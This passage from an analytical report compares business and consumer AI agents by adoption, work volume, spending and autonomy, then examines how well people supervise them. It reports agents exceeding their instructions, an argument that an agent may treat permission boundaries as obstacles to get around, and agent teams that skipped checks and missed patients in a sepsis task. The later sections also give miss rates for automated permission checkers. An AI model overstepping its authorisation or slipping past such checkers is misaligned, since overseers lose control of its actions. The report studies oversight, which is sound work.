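Even under a strict definition of deployment, a company with one agent in its IT department counts the same as a company with thousands, so the share of companies with agents doesn't show how much the agents do. In KPMG's US survey, the share of companies coordinating several agents across their operations doubled from 9% to 18% in the second quarter of 2026, while the share with any agents barely moved, which suggests that companies that already had agents were adding more. Blake puts the share coordinating several agents at 25% for the third quarter. The US survey is part of a global one, and KPMG's *Global leaders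 prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026) reports that across 20 countries 32% of companies were deploying and scaling agents and a further 27% were coordinating several.

A company can also scale back its agents and still be counted as a user. PPC Land reports that nearly half of the large organisations in KPMG's global survey for the second quarter had narrowed, delayed or paused their agent deployments because operating costs had begun to exceed the value produced. Many of them presumably still told KPMG that they used agents. Only 7% of the 2,145 senior leaders surveyed said that their organisation had reached its established return on investment.

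### How many people have agents

Consumers took up chatbots quickly. *Shoppers Trust Banks Over Retailers to Let AI Buy*, from the payments news and research company PYMNTS, cites a survey in which 64% of American adults said they used AI for work, personal tasks or both. The 64% is close to KPMG's 62% for large companies, but KPMG's figure is about agents, while the survey's includes anyone who has asked a chatbot for a recipe.

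Many consumers are also open to agents, at least for shopping. PYMNTS's *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping* draws on a survey of 2,299 US adults, published in January 2026. Saying yes to the idea is comparable to a company exploring agents, and it doesn't mean that 70% of adults have one. PYMNTS also found that people were already setting firm limits on what an agent could do with their money.

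Studies of what people do with agents are rarer. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025), by researchers at Harvard and the AI search company Perplexity, analysed hundreds of millions of interactions with Comet, Perplexity's browser. Its built-in agent can click through websites and fill in forms. Personal purposes accounted for 55% of requests to the agent, professional purposes for 30% and education for 16%. This is good evidence that people use agents, and not only chatbots, in their private lives. But individuals choose Comet for themselves, so work was unlikely to dominate, and the study does not show how many people use browser agents overall.

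Use of OpenClaw is even harder to measure. It is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. By early February 2026, its page on GitHub, a site where developers share code, had more than 100,000 stars. Stars are roughly equivalent to bookmarks, and people can add one without installing the software. People who do install it may use it for a business, their family or both, and no provider records which.

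The largest numbers for consumer agents come from China, where a few companies own both the chatbots and the shops. In January 2026, the e-commerce company Alibaba connected its Qwen app to its shopping, food-delivery and payment services. According to Alibaba, people placed more than 120 million orders through the app in six days of a promotion that February. The company budgeted 3 billion yuan for the campaign, including vouchers for free drinks. The orders show how quickly a consumer agent can reach a mass market when its provider subsidizes purchases, but they are weak evidence of what people would do without vouchers. People also give the agent very little autonomy when they ask for a milk tea and then confirm the order.

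In December 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released a phone assistant that could operate other companies' apps by reading the screen and tapping buttons. WeChat and other large apps soon restricted it. A household's agent depends on shops, banks and messaging services that may refuse it access, whereas a company's IT department can connect an agent to the company's own software.

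The share of companies that have agents is not comparable to the share of people who have them. An agent that 1% of American adults used would have more than 2.5 million users. Consumer agents could therefore have more users than business agents even if a far larger share of companies than of households had adopted one.

### How much work agents do

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published an unusually direct measure of how much work business agents do, though only within its own company. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) compares the hours worked by agents and employees. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee.

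An hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, because one employee can run several agents at once and some of the agents' time may go on failed attempts. Wilmers and colleagues therefore also looked at output. Anthropic was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts, and the same employees produced more as they adopted new tools. Few companies resemble Anthropic, which builds the agents, employs many programmers and gains commercially from showing that its products work. Its ratio is better read as a sign of how far a business can go in using agents than as an estimate for most businesses.

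Companies further from the AI industry describe a similar change on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies included law firms, trucking companies, manufacturers and publishers, according to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026). Most of the uses interviewees described increased output rather than cutting costs. They reported few layoffs but less hiring, and coding agents were letting staff in sales, finance and operations build their own tools.

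The researchers could categorise about 100 examples of this AI-built software. Faisal reports that 80% automated something people had done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets or chasing documents, and 20% replaced existing software. Asking companies whether they have bought an agent would miss much of this activity. But some of the tools may not be agents. A coding agent can write a script that updates a spreadsheet the same way every night, and the script makes no decisions. The interviews can't provide a total either, because the researchers interviewed only Anthropic's customers and chose them for variety.

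Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, classifies samples of conversations by purpose. In spring 2026, Anthropic found that personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. These figures combine ordinary chat with Cowork, an agent for office tasks and other work on a computer. Personal use was lower in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and in traffic through the API, which lets other companies' software call the model directly.

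People appear to use Claude's most agent-like products mostly for work, and its chatbot for a more even mix of work and personal tasks. That supports the view that businesses lead in volume, but these categories don't exactly match business and consumer agents. A freelance programmer's session in Claude Code counts as work although no employer deployed the agent, and an outside company could build a household agent on the API. Counting conversations is also a poor way to measure volume, because a question about the weather and a coding session lasting several hours each count once.

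Anthropic found that personal use of Claude.ai, its website for chatting with Claude, rose from 35% of the total in November 2025 to 42% in February 2026. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because some students were on holiday, so work's share was about 46% in both months. The newest users also devoted more of their conversations to personal matters, at 44%, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier.

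Business traffic was more concentrated. Anthropic (2026) found that nearly half of API traffic in November 2025 involved computing and mathematical tasks, mostly coding. Office and administrative work had risen three percentage points since August, to 13%, which Anthropic took as a sign that companies were automating routine work such as email, document processing and scheduling. By February, the share of traffic had at least doubled for both sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, and automated trading, such as monitoring markets and proposing investments.

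The main evidence that consumers are ahead is Alibaba's promotion, which averaged 20 million orders a day. Each installation of Microsoft's invoice agent is capped at 500 tasks a day, so it would take 40,000 of them to complete as many. Consumers might therefore have been ahead that week in the number of tasks, at least in China. But ordering a drink takes seconds, and an agent that spends an afternoon rewriting software does far more work. Most of the evidence of long tasks comes from workplaces, so businesses probably lead in the total amount of work agents do, but nobody has added it up.

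### How much money goes on agents

Companies plan to spend heavily on AI, though their budgets cover much more than agents. In KPMG's second-quarter survey, American business leaders expected their companies to invest a weighted average of $202 million over the following 12 months, about the same as the $207 million reported the previous quarter. Banks expected to invest an average of $170 million, and asset managers and private equity firms $103 million.

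Blake cites a forecast by the consulting firm Deloitte for what Blake calls the autonomous enterprise market. Deloitte puts it at $8.5 billion for 2026 and expects it to be at least four times as large by 2030, at $35 billion to $45 billion. If each of the 204 leaders in KPMG's survey invested $202 million, their companies would spend about $41 billion, nearly five times Deloitte's figure for the whole market in 2026. Either the two firms define spending very differently or most of the money goes to other kinds of AI, so a rise in AI budgets shows little about agents.

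Many companies could not tell whether they were using AI more or paying more for each use, even if a survey asked. KPMG found that only 26% had a full, real-time view of what their AI systems cost to run. Either change could help explain why, as Blake reports, about 93% of participants in the third-quarter survey had exceeded their AI budgets. According to Blake, McKinsey estimates that agent tasks require five to 30 times as much computation as a chatbot query. Meanwhile, the price of a given level of capability has fallen steeply. Spending may therefore rise faster than the number of tasks when companies replace chatbots with agents, or more slowly when prices drop.

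Consumer spending on agents is even harder to isolate. Many people get an agent free with an app, or as one feature of a chatbot subscription they may have bought for other reasons. A provider can recover its costs from shops, advertising or investors.

The value of the goods that agents buy is separate from the revenue that agent providers earn. If a consumer's agent orders a $1,000 sofa, the shop receives $1,000 and the agent's provider may receive a small commission or nothing. Visa's suggestion that businesses may be the first to let agents make purchases at scale is a forecast rather than a measurement. Visa is well placed to make it because it operates one of the largest card networks. It earns money whether businesses or consumers pay by card, but it also has an interest in persuading merchants and banks that agent payments are coming.

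Businesses almost certainly spend more directly on agents than consumers do, since they buy them as separate products and pay for heavy use, while consumers often pay nothing extra. How much more is unknown. Some of the money may be wasted. Blake cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that companies will cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027.

### How much people let agents do

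Large companies use agents but often don't let them change anything. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* describes a May 2026 survey of 60 senior technology executives at American goods companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. All the wholesalers, 90% of the retailers and 85% of the construction firms gave agents read-only access. These agents can find a supplier's record or an overdue invoice, but an employee has to make any changes.

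In the survey, 5% of retailers let agents carry out actions with human approval, and no companies in other industries did. No company fully allowed autonomous action. The survey covered 60 executives across several industries, so that 5% may be a single retailer. The sample is too small to show a difference between retailers and builders, but nearly every company reported that it didn't let agents carry out actions, and that result is hard to dismiss.

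These results are compatible with KPMG's much higher deployment figures, because an agent that only searches a database still counts as deployed. Restrictions on agents also don't always reflect a lack of interest in AI. Wholesalers used AI for 35 of the 75 tasks in the survey, more than any other group, yet they were the most uniform in limiting agents to look-ups. 85% of them wanted AI to act with some independence under human oversight within five years, and none named full autonomy as the main goal.

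Other surveys support this. Harvard Business Review's research service surveyed 603 business and technology leaders in July 2025 and found that only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own (Lichtenberg, 2025). The sponsors, Amazon Web Services and Workato, both sell automation, so they had little reason to want such a low figure. But the survey is well over a year old, and "fully trust" is a demanding standard. A manager could let an agent issue refunds below $50 without fully trusting it.

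Some companies do let agents act. PYMNTS found in separate research that firms using agents that can act autonomously had automated up to 95% of their work on accounts receivable, the money customers owe them, compared with 38% at firms without such agents. The 95% is a maximum rather than a typical result, and firms that had already automated their accounts may be most willing to try agents. Still, a survey of goods companies does not represent every business, particularly software firms, whose coding agents change files all the time.

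Anthropic's data on automation cover more kinds of work. Anthropic calls a conversation automated if the user hands over a task with little further involvement, for instance by asking for a translation or pasting in error messages until a program works. It calls a conversation augmented if the user works on the task with Claude, asks it to check something or tries to learn. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic found that 77% of business use through the API was automated, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai.

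The gap later became less clear. In the January 2026 report, based on November data, automation on Claude.ai was 45%, down from 49% in August, while automated use remained dominant on the API. In the March report, based on February data, augmentation on Claude.ai rose slightly again, and automation on the API "decreased sharply".

That fall may partly reflect how the software records tasks rather than greater caution among businesses. Claude Code had come to make up a large share of the API sample, and it splits a coding job into many smaller calls, which Anthropic's system labels as distinct tasks. A job that a programmer delegated with one instruction may therefore be classified differently once it is split. The March report also describes augmentation on the API as increasing only slightly, which is hard to reconcile with a sharp fall in automation unless many of the remaining records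 fit neither category. Anthropic still described API use as far more likely than chat to consist of direct instructions with less need for a person.

The June report put more weight on a different measure, which rates from 1 to 5 how much Claude decides for itself. This measure is closer to what Feng and colleagues mean by autonomy. Building a website involves many decisions, while a translation can be fully automated and still leave the model few, because the original text largely determines the answer.

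On this scale, conversations in Claude Code averaged 0.37 points more autonomy than those in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kind of task. A blog post typically took 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. When Anthropic compared only sessions that used its Sonnet model, a gap of 0.26 points remained. The product seems to influence how much people delegate, which supports Feng and colleagues' claim that autonomy is a design decision.

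Claude Code has less personal use than chat, so this is some evidence that businesses grant more autonomy than consumers, at least in coding. It is not evidence that people delegate more as they gain experience. In the March report, people who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely than newcomers to hand over whole tasks.

Consumers are also selective about what they delegate. Forrester's *Consumers Aren't Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that many people will let an agent recommend and compare products, and some are comfortable letting it fill a shopping basket on its own. But consumers are reluctant to let agents pay. Participants wanted spending limits, the chance to approve purchases and a clear account of what the agent had done.

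This reluctance resembles the goods companies' look-up rule, but the consumer's limit comes later in the process, because filling a basket changes something on a website, if only until the owner empties it. A small number of enthusiasts go much further, using browser agents at levels 4 and 5 or OpenClaw, which can act across whatever accounts its owner connects. The typical consumer may still be cautious while the most permissive consumer deployments exceed what any cautious company would approve. An average would hide these permissive deployments, which most need safety assurance.

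### A forecast that businesses would act first

FourKites, a supply-chain software company, predicted that consumer AI would stay "read-only" in 2026, meaning it could retrieve and summarise information but not place an order or change a booking. FourKites sells AI agents to shippers and other logistics businesses, so it has a commercial reason to present consumer AI as limited and business AI as ready to act.

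The prediction that all consumer AI would remain read-only was already doubtful when 2026 began, since Staufer and colleagues' catalogue of agents at the end of 2025 included several that could carry out errands on websites. In February, Alibaba's customers placed millions of orders through Qwen, though vouchers inflated that number. By December, the households that Lorica described were letting agents order groceries and negotiate bills, though this evidence is anecdotal. Even so, one working consumer agent that places orders is enough to refute the prediction.

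FourKites' claim would be better supported if it said only that most consumer use would be read-only. Forrester's findings suggest that many consumers still don't want an agent to make payments, and much of what people do with Claude is ask for explanations or advice.

In May 2026, nearly all the large goods companies in PYMNTS's survey limited agents to read-only access. These wholesalers, retailers and builders are close to the market that FourKites serves. Other businesses were letting coding agents change software and accounting agents draft entries. What an agent could do to the accounts, and how easily someone could undo it, seem to have mattered more than whether its customer was a business.

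### Which side is ahead

The table gives the best available figure for business agents and for consumer agents. Only the business surveys have been repeated often enough to show a growth rate, so most of the comparisons show levels of adoption rather than how fast it is growing.

| Measure | Business agents | Consumer agents | Which side leads | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 62% of large companies deploying or developing agents (Blake); 40% of large organisations scaling them (Tinkoff and colleagues) | No count of people with agents; 64% of US adults use AI of any kind (PYMNTS) | Unknown | No comparable figure: one side counts companies and the other counts people |
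| Growth in users | Scaling up from 27% to 40% in a year at large organisations, flat at 22% at smaller ones (Tinkoff and colleagues) | No repeated survey of agent use | Unknown | No comparable figure |
| Volume of work | Six agent hours for each employee hour at one extreme adopter (Wilmers and colleagues) | 120 million orders in six days, during Alibaba's promotion | Probably businesses | Low: no shared unit of work and no totals |
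| Spending on agents | Forecast of $8.5 billion for 2026 (Deloitte, in Blake) | No figure separate from chatbot subscriptions and free apps | Businesses | High for the direction, low for the size of the gap |
| Autonomy in coding | 0.37 points more in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, on a scale of 1 to 5 (Anthropic) | Personal use is lower in Claude Code; no separate autonomy score | Probably businesses | Moderate: one provider, and some users are individuals |
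| Autonomy in purchases and other transactions | Look-up access only at 85% to 100% of large goods companies, depending on the industry (PYMNTS) | Some people let agents fill baskets, but many refuse to let them pay (Forrester); some browser agents run at levels 4 and 5 | Consumers, among the most permissive users | Low: small business sample and no count of permissive consumers |

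## Finding out who supervises an agent

A company can name a supervisor for every agent it runs and still have nobody who would notice a mistake. For example, a supervisor may have 300 drafts to get through in a morning. To find out whether anyone supervises an agent in practice, it helps to pick one action the agent could get wrong and ask six questions about it. Who sees the action? Do they see it before or after it takes effect? Do they know enough to recognise that it is wrong? Do they have time to check? Can they stop or undo it? Do they have a reason to object?

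A bad answer to just one of the six questions can make supervision useless. The trainee at the Wilpinjong coal mine, for instance, was busy with a different bulldozer when one hit the excavator. The easiest question to overlook is whether the supervisor has a reason to object. An accounts clerk who rejects a draft may have to ring the supplier and chase a colleague for the order, while approving it takes one click. If the manager counts invoices cleared per day, the clerk has a reason to let a doubtful one through.

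The table answers the questions for typical versions of three deployments. A particular company or family may do better or worse.

| Question | Employee's coding agent | Back-office invoice agent | Household agent for groceries and bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the action? | The employee who set the task | A supervisor in accounts | The owner, if they look |
| Before or after? | Before, if the employee approves each command; otherwise afterwards, in the changed files | Before the invoice is posted | Before payment, if the agent asks; otherwise on the bank statement |
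| With what knowledge? | Usually enough to judge the code, with tests to help | The invoice and the draft, but not always whether anyone ordered the goods | What the family wanted, but seldom what a fair price would be |
| With how much time? | Seconds per command, and less with several agents running | A minute or so per invoice on a busy day | Whatever is left of the evening |
| With what power? | Can interrupt the agent, and can often restore the old files | Can refuse to post the invoice or stop the task | Can refuse a purchase, but a refund depends on the shop |
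| With what reason to object? | Answers for the code, but also has to finish it | Catching errors is part of the job, but so is clearing the queue | It is their own money, but they delegated the chore to stop thinking about it |

The invoice agent does best, mainly because it cannot post anything without approval. It is weaker on knowledge, because the supervisor has to look up whether anyone ordered the goods. It is also weaker on time, because checking 500 invoices a day, Microsoft's cap, would take more than eight hours at one minute each.

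Supervision of the coding agent depends on the employee's settings, which the employer may not know. The household agent's owner has a better reason to object than either employee, since a mistake costs them money directly. But the owner has no colleague, auditor or anyone else who might catch what they missed.

### What developers report

Many businesses limited how much their early agents could do without a person. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in production or in a pilot. Of these agents, 68% ran for at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's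 coverage, then reviews medical necessity, and finally identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but can't change the plan.

Teams told the interviewers that they deployed agents internally first because mistakes do less harm there and people who could catch them were nearby. Of the surveyed agents, 52% mainly served the company's own employees. Several teams also limited what an agent could do, which reduces the supervision it needs. One agent investigated faults in live software and wrote bug reports for engineers, but could not change the software.

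Pan and colleagues also report that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation. Only 31 people answered the question, and they could choose more than one method, so the figure means that about 23 of them used human evaluation, often alongside another method. Because evaluation includes testing before launch, the figure doesn't show how many agents had a person checking their work once they were running.

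Two teams described a more careful arrangement for live work, in which a second model scored its confidence in each of the agent's answers and the doubtful ones went to an expert. The teams also sent the expert a random sample of the high-scoring answers, because nobody would otherwise find the errors that both models were confident about.

The study covers April to November 2025, so it is more than a year old, and agents have become much more capable since. Pan and colleagues recruited survey respondents through events at the University of California, Berkeley, online communities and their own professional networks, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Developers described their own systems, and a team with a badly supervised agent had little reason to volunteer for an interview.

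### What the records show

Usage data avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on what developers choose to tell a researcher. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) that customers' software made through the company's API. Anthropic had a Claude model judge each call from its context. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible.

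The 73% figure is probably too high. When Anthropic's researchers checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved, but it sometimes judged that a person was involved when nobody was. An agent that moderates messages, for instance, handles text written by people who are not supervising it. The figure could also miss some supervision, because a customer may review the work later in a system that Anthropic can't see.

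The 0.8% is only partly reassuring. It amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample, and Anthropic's examples of irreversible actions include emailing a customer. A reversible action can also do lasting harm if nobody notices it in time. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people routinely restore earlier versions of files, so the share of irreversible actions could be higher in work that involves money or customers.

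People were less involved in the harder tasks. Anthropic found signs of a person in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This is partly because people don't want to approve several hundred steps one at a time. But it also means that the tasks with the most opportunities for error had the least supervision.

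A similar change happens as people gain experience with Claude Code. By default, it needs the user's approval to run a command or change a file, but users can turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5% for new users.

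Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. A new user who approves every command has little need to interrupt, whereas an experienced one lets the agent run, watches it and steps in when something looks wrong. On this reading, people become better supervisors because they focus their attention where it matters. Records of how Anthropic's own staff used Claude Code are consistent with this. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

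The same numbers could also mean that people stop checking because nothing has gone badly wrong so far. Interruptions don't always mean that someone was watching for errors. In Anthropic's sample, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input whether or not anyone is supervising. They still let about 91% of turns run without interrupting.

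Choosing between the two explanations would require knowing what share of harmful actions each group caught, but interruptions reveal only the errors that somebody noticed. Anthropic's reading is plausible for programming, where a failed test will often alert a user who has stopped reading every line. It is less convincing for contracts or accounts. Anthropic itself notes that software is unusually easy to test and review.

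The agent does some of the supervision itself by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Asking helps when the agent can tell that an instruction is ambiguous, but not when it has misunderstood the job without any sign of doubt, which is when a supervisor is most useful.

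### One person with many agents

Supervision also runs short when a business adds agents without adding people to supervise them. A supervisor who can check 100 tasks a day can review all the work of one agent that completes 100 tasks a day, but only about 17% of the work of six such agents. In the earlier inequality for when an agent pays for itself, N rises sixfold and r, the share reviewed, falls to a sixth.

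Anthropic's six agent hours for each employee hour come close to that ratio. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck, and estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a commentary by a software engineer, breaks the estimate down by department. Reading a week of their agents' output would take employees 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who did nothing but read for a 40-hour week would get through less than a tenth of it.

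These figures assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute and are only a rough guide to how much supervision is possible. Much of what an agent writes is intermediate work that nobody needs to see, particularly in programming, where people can test the result. But checking a contract takes longer than reading it. The finance figure is more worrying for anyone who relies on a human reviewer, because errors in accounts are harder to detect with an automatic test and reading alone would take more than a full week.

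The same study describes the pressure on people who check agents' work. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents were waiting for a person during 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. An employee who spends ten minutes checking one agent's work may leave five others idle, and so has a reason to hurry. The agents' requests also don't show which one most needs those ten minutes. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared the agents to children asking for a juice box as urgently as if they had cut a finger.

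Employees have responded by managing agents more and doing less of the work themselves. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of interactive sessions devoted to this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. Some of it is building more automation, including an agent that sorts other agents' requests and agents that review other agents' output. Any company that adds agents without adding reviewers will have to let agents wait, check less of their work, or hand some of the checking to software.

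### Why people miss automated errors

More time would not solve the whole problem, because people also tend to trust a machine that is usually right. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some students had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid that watched the instruments and announced when something needed attention. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid and watched the instruments themselves.

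Both groups could see the same instruments, so the students with the aid did not lack information. Some also followed the aid's advice when it was wrong, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. In an office, a clerk might similarly approve the account an agent has proposed even though the attached invoice clearly shows the correct one.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in 1993 that workload and reliability both affect how well people monitor automation. Participants who monitored an automated system while handling other flight tasks were much worse at noticing its failures if it had been consistently reliable than if its reliability had varied. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed nearly all the failures. Giving a dependable agent a busy supervisor combines the two conditions in which people did worst, and it also makes the agent most profitable.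 Reading a contract differs a good deal from watching a gauge, so the percentages may not carry over to office work, though the reasons for inattention are much the same.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users of its coding agent, in which people who face too many permission requests stop paying close attention to them. Users accept 93% of the requests, so they get little practice at refusing. The high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of what the agent proposes is presumably fine. The figure also combines harmless and dangerous requests, so it doesn't show whether people accept both at nearly the same rate, which would be alarming.

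### Agents that check other agents

If people can't read everything, they may want to let agents check each other's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of agents look after safety as well as a single agent does. One experiment asked for a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other.

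Either a single agent did the whole job or a project-manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only five with Opus 4.1 and about one with Sonnet 4.6.

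Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem once they had. When the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the gap shrank to about four points and was no longer statistically significant.

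Neither a group chat nor extra reviewers reliably helped, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems across the whole system. The most dependable remedy was to make one programmer agent the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the project manager write a document setting out what safety required. Teams with a safety lead tested the whole program and fixed the problems they found, while the document apparently made each agent more cautious within its own part.

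The evidence for diffused responsibility is weaker outside the sepsis task. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the gap was three points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models. The three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised Opus 4.1's teams above the ethical standard of a single agent. Every model came from Anthropic, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

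The experiments involved no human supervisors, although the researchers took the idea from studies of people who fail to help in an emergency when others are present. The same thing can happen in a company's chain of approval. If an agent drafts an invoice, a clerk approves it and a manager signs off the day's batch, the clerk and the manager may each assume that somebody else compared the invoice with the order. In that case, the second signature adds little. Making one person responsible for the whole process, with the authority to stop it, would probably be more useful.

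### Software that approves actions

Several developers of coding agents now let software answer permission requests that would otherwise go to a person. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) measures such a checker's mistakes by its miss rate, the share of unauthorised actions that it approves, and its false-block rate, the share of authorised actions that it blocks. Readers need both rates to judge a checker, because it could get a miss rate of zero by blocking everything or a false-block rate of zero by approving everything.

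Anthropic has published both for Claude Code's auto mode. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the project folder. A fast yes-or-no filter, set to lean towards blocking, screens everything else. If it flags an action, a slower check reasons about the action and makes the final decision. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might lead it to approve something it should block.

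| Test of Claude Code's auto mode | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check made the product much less annoying but somewhat less safe. If 50 of an agent's 10,000 actions were unauthorised (an illustrative figure), the complete system would, at the published rates, wrongly block about 40 harmless actions and let eight or nine unauthorised ones through. The test included only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

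In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to "clean up" proposed changes does not give permission to overwrite their history. *Explicit authorization scope* suggests in its title that instructions should state exactly what the agent may change. Vague instructions are a problem for human reviewers too, particularly if someone else wrote them.

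Anthropic considers auto mode substantially better than having no checks, but arguably worse than a person who examines every action carefully. It is unknown whether it beats an ordinary, tired person. The test's 52 real cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they could not include errors that nobody noticed. A fair comparison would give the same actions to people who had already spent an afternoon approving requests.

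Other developers' figures mostly show how rarely their software interrupts work. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the checker in Cursor, another coding tool, blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. They give no miss rate. OpenAI reports that its coding agent, Codex, stops for human approval about 200 times less often with automatic review, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it receives. A high approval rate is reassuring only if nearly all the requests were harmless.

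The case for separating the agent from its reviewer is reasonably strong. OpenAI argues that an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat a permission boundary as an obstacle to get around, while a reviewer only has to decide whether the action should go ahead. But adding more reviewers can make a system unusable. In one configuration tested in *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a second automated reviewer prevented one wrong approval but vetoed 171 legitimate requests, enough that an office using it would soon switch it off.

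Auto mode turns to a person only after its checker blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. It then stops the agent and asks the user what to do, or shuts the process down if the agent is running where no user can answer. This takes far less human attention than approving every command, but if the checker wrongly approves an action, the user has no chance to stop it unless they happen to be watching.

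### Firms that are keeping human review

Some businesses seem to be reconsidering whether to remove human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports two surveys in which the technology publication VentureBeat asked whether organisations let their autonomous agents change live systems on the basis of automated tests alone. In July 2026, 75% either allowed this for certain changes or were preparing to within a year. In August, 56% did, with 32% already allowing it and 24% working towards it. The share expecting to keep human review rose from 20% to 42%.

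A fall of 19 percentage points in a month is suspiciously fast. Each survey used a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat's readers and panel members, and the August group had only 140 people. That group also included more people with the final say over AI purchases, though this doesn't explain the fall, because the figure for those people alone dropped from 88% to 61%. The two groups may have differed in other ways. The surveys are better evidence that firms disagree about human review than that the whole market has turned back towards it.

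Firms have good reason not to rely on automated tests alone. Among the August respondents whose organisations test AI before deployment, 61% said at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers within the previous 12 months. Plumb does not claim that these failures caused the change of mind. Keeping a human approver doesn't guarantee good review either. The surveys recorded whether a person reviews changes, but not how many they review in an hour or how often they refuse one.

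### Whether business supervision is better

Businesses have better means of supervising agents than households do, and Pan and colleagues' interviews show that some teams used them in 2025. When an agent needs approval to complete an action, and the reviewer has the time and knowledge to judge the action, business supervision is probably better than most households can manage.

Outside such cases, companies assume good supervision more often than they demonstrate it. The usage data and surveys show that people are present, approve requests and sometimes interrupt, but not what share of harmful actions they catch. Companies buying agents hope the agents will become more reliable and more numerous, but the experiments on automation and the reading times at Anthropic suggest that people will then catch a smaller share of harmful actions.

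None of these studies reports separately on how consumers supervise agents. Anthropic's study of autonomy does not distinguish businesses from private users. Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents, VentureBeat surveyed organisations, and Wilmers and colleagues studied a single employer. Forrester found that consumers say they want to approve purchases, but they may well tire of the requests, as programmers do. A comparison with businesses would need data on how often households let an agent act without asking, how often they stop it and how many of its mistakes they find.

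Until someone collects such data, we can't assume that businesses always supervise their agents better than consumers do. A consumer who approves three purchases a week with their own money may read each one properly, while a clerk with several hundred drafts to clear may not read any of them, despite having a job title, a log and an audit trail.

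## Working out who bears the harm

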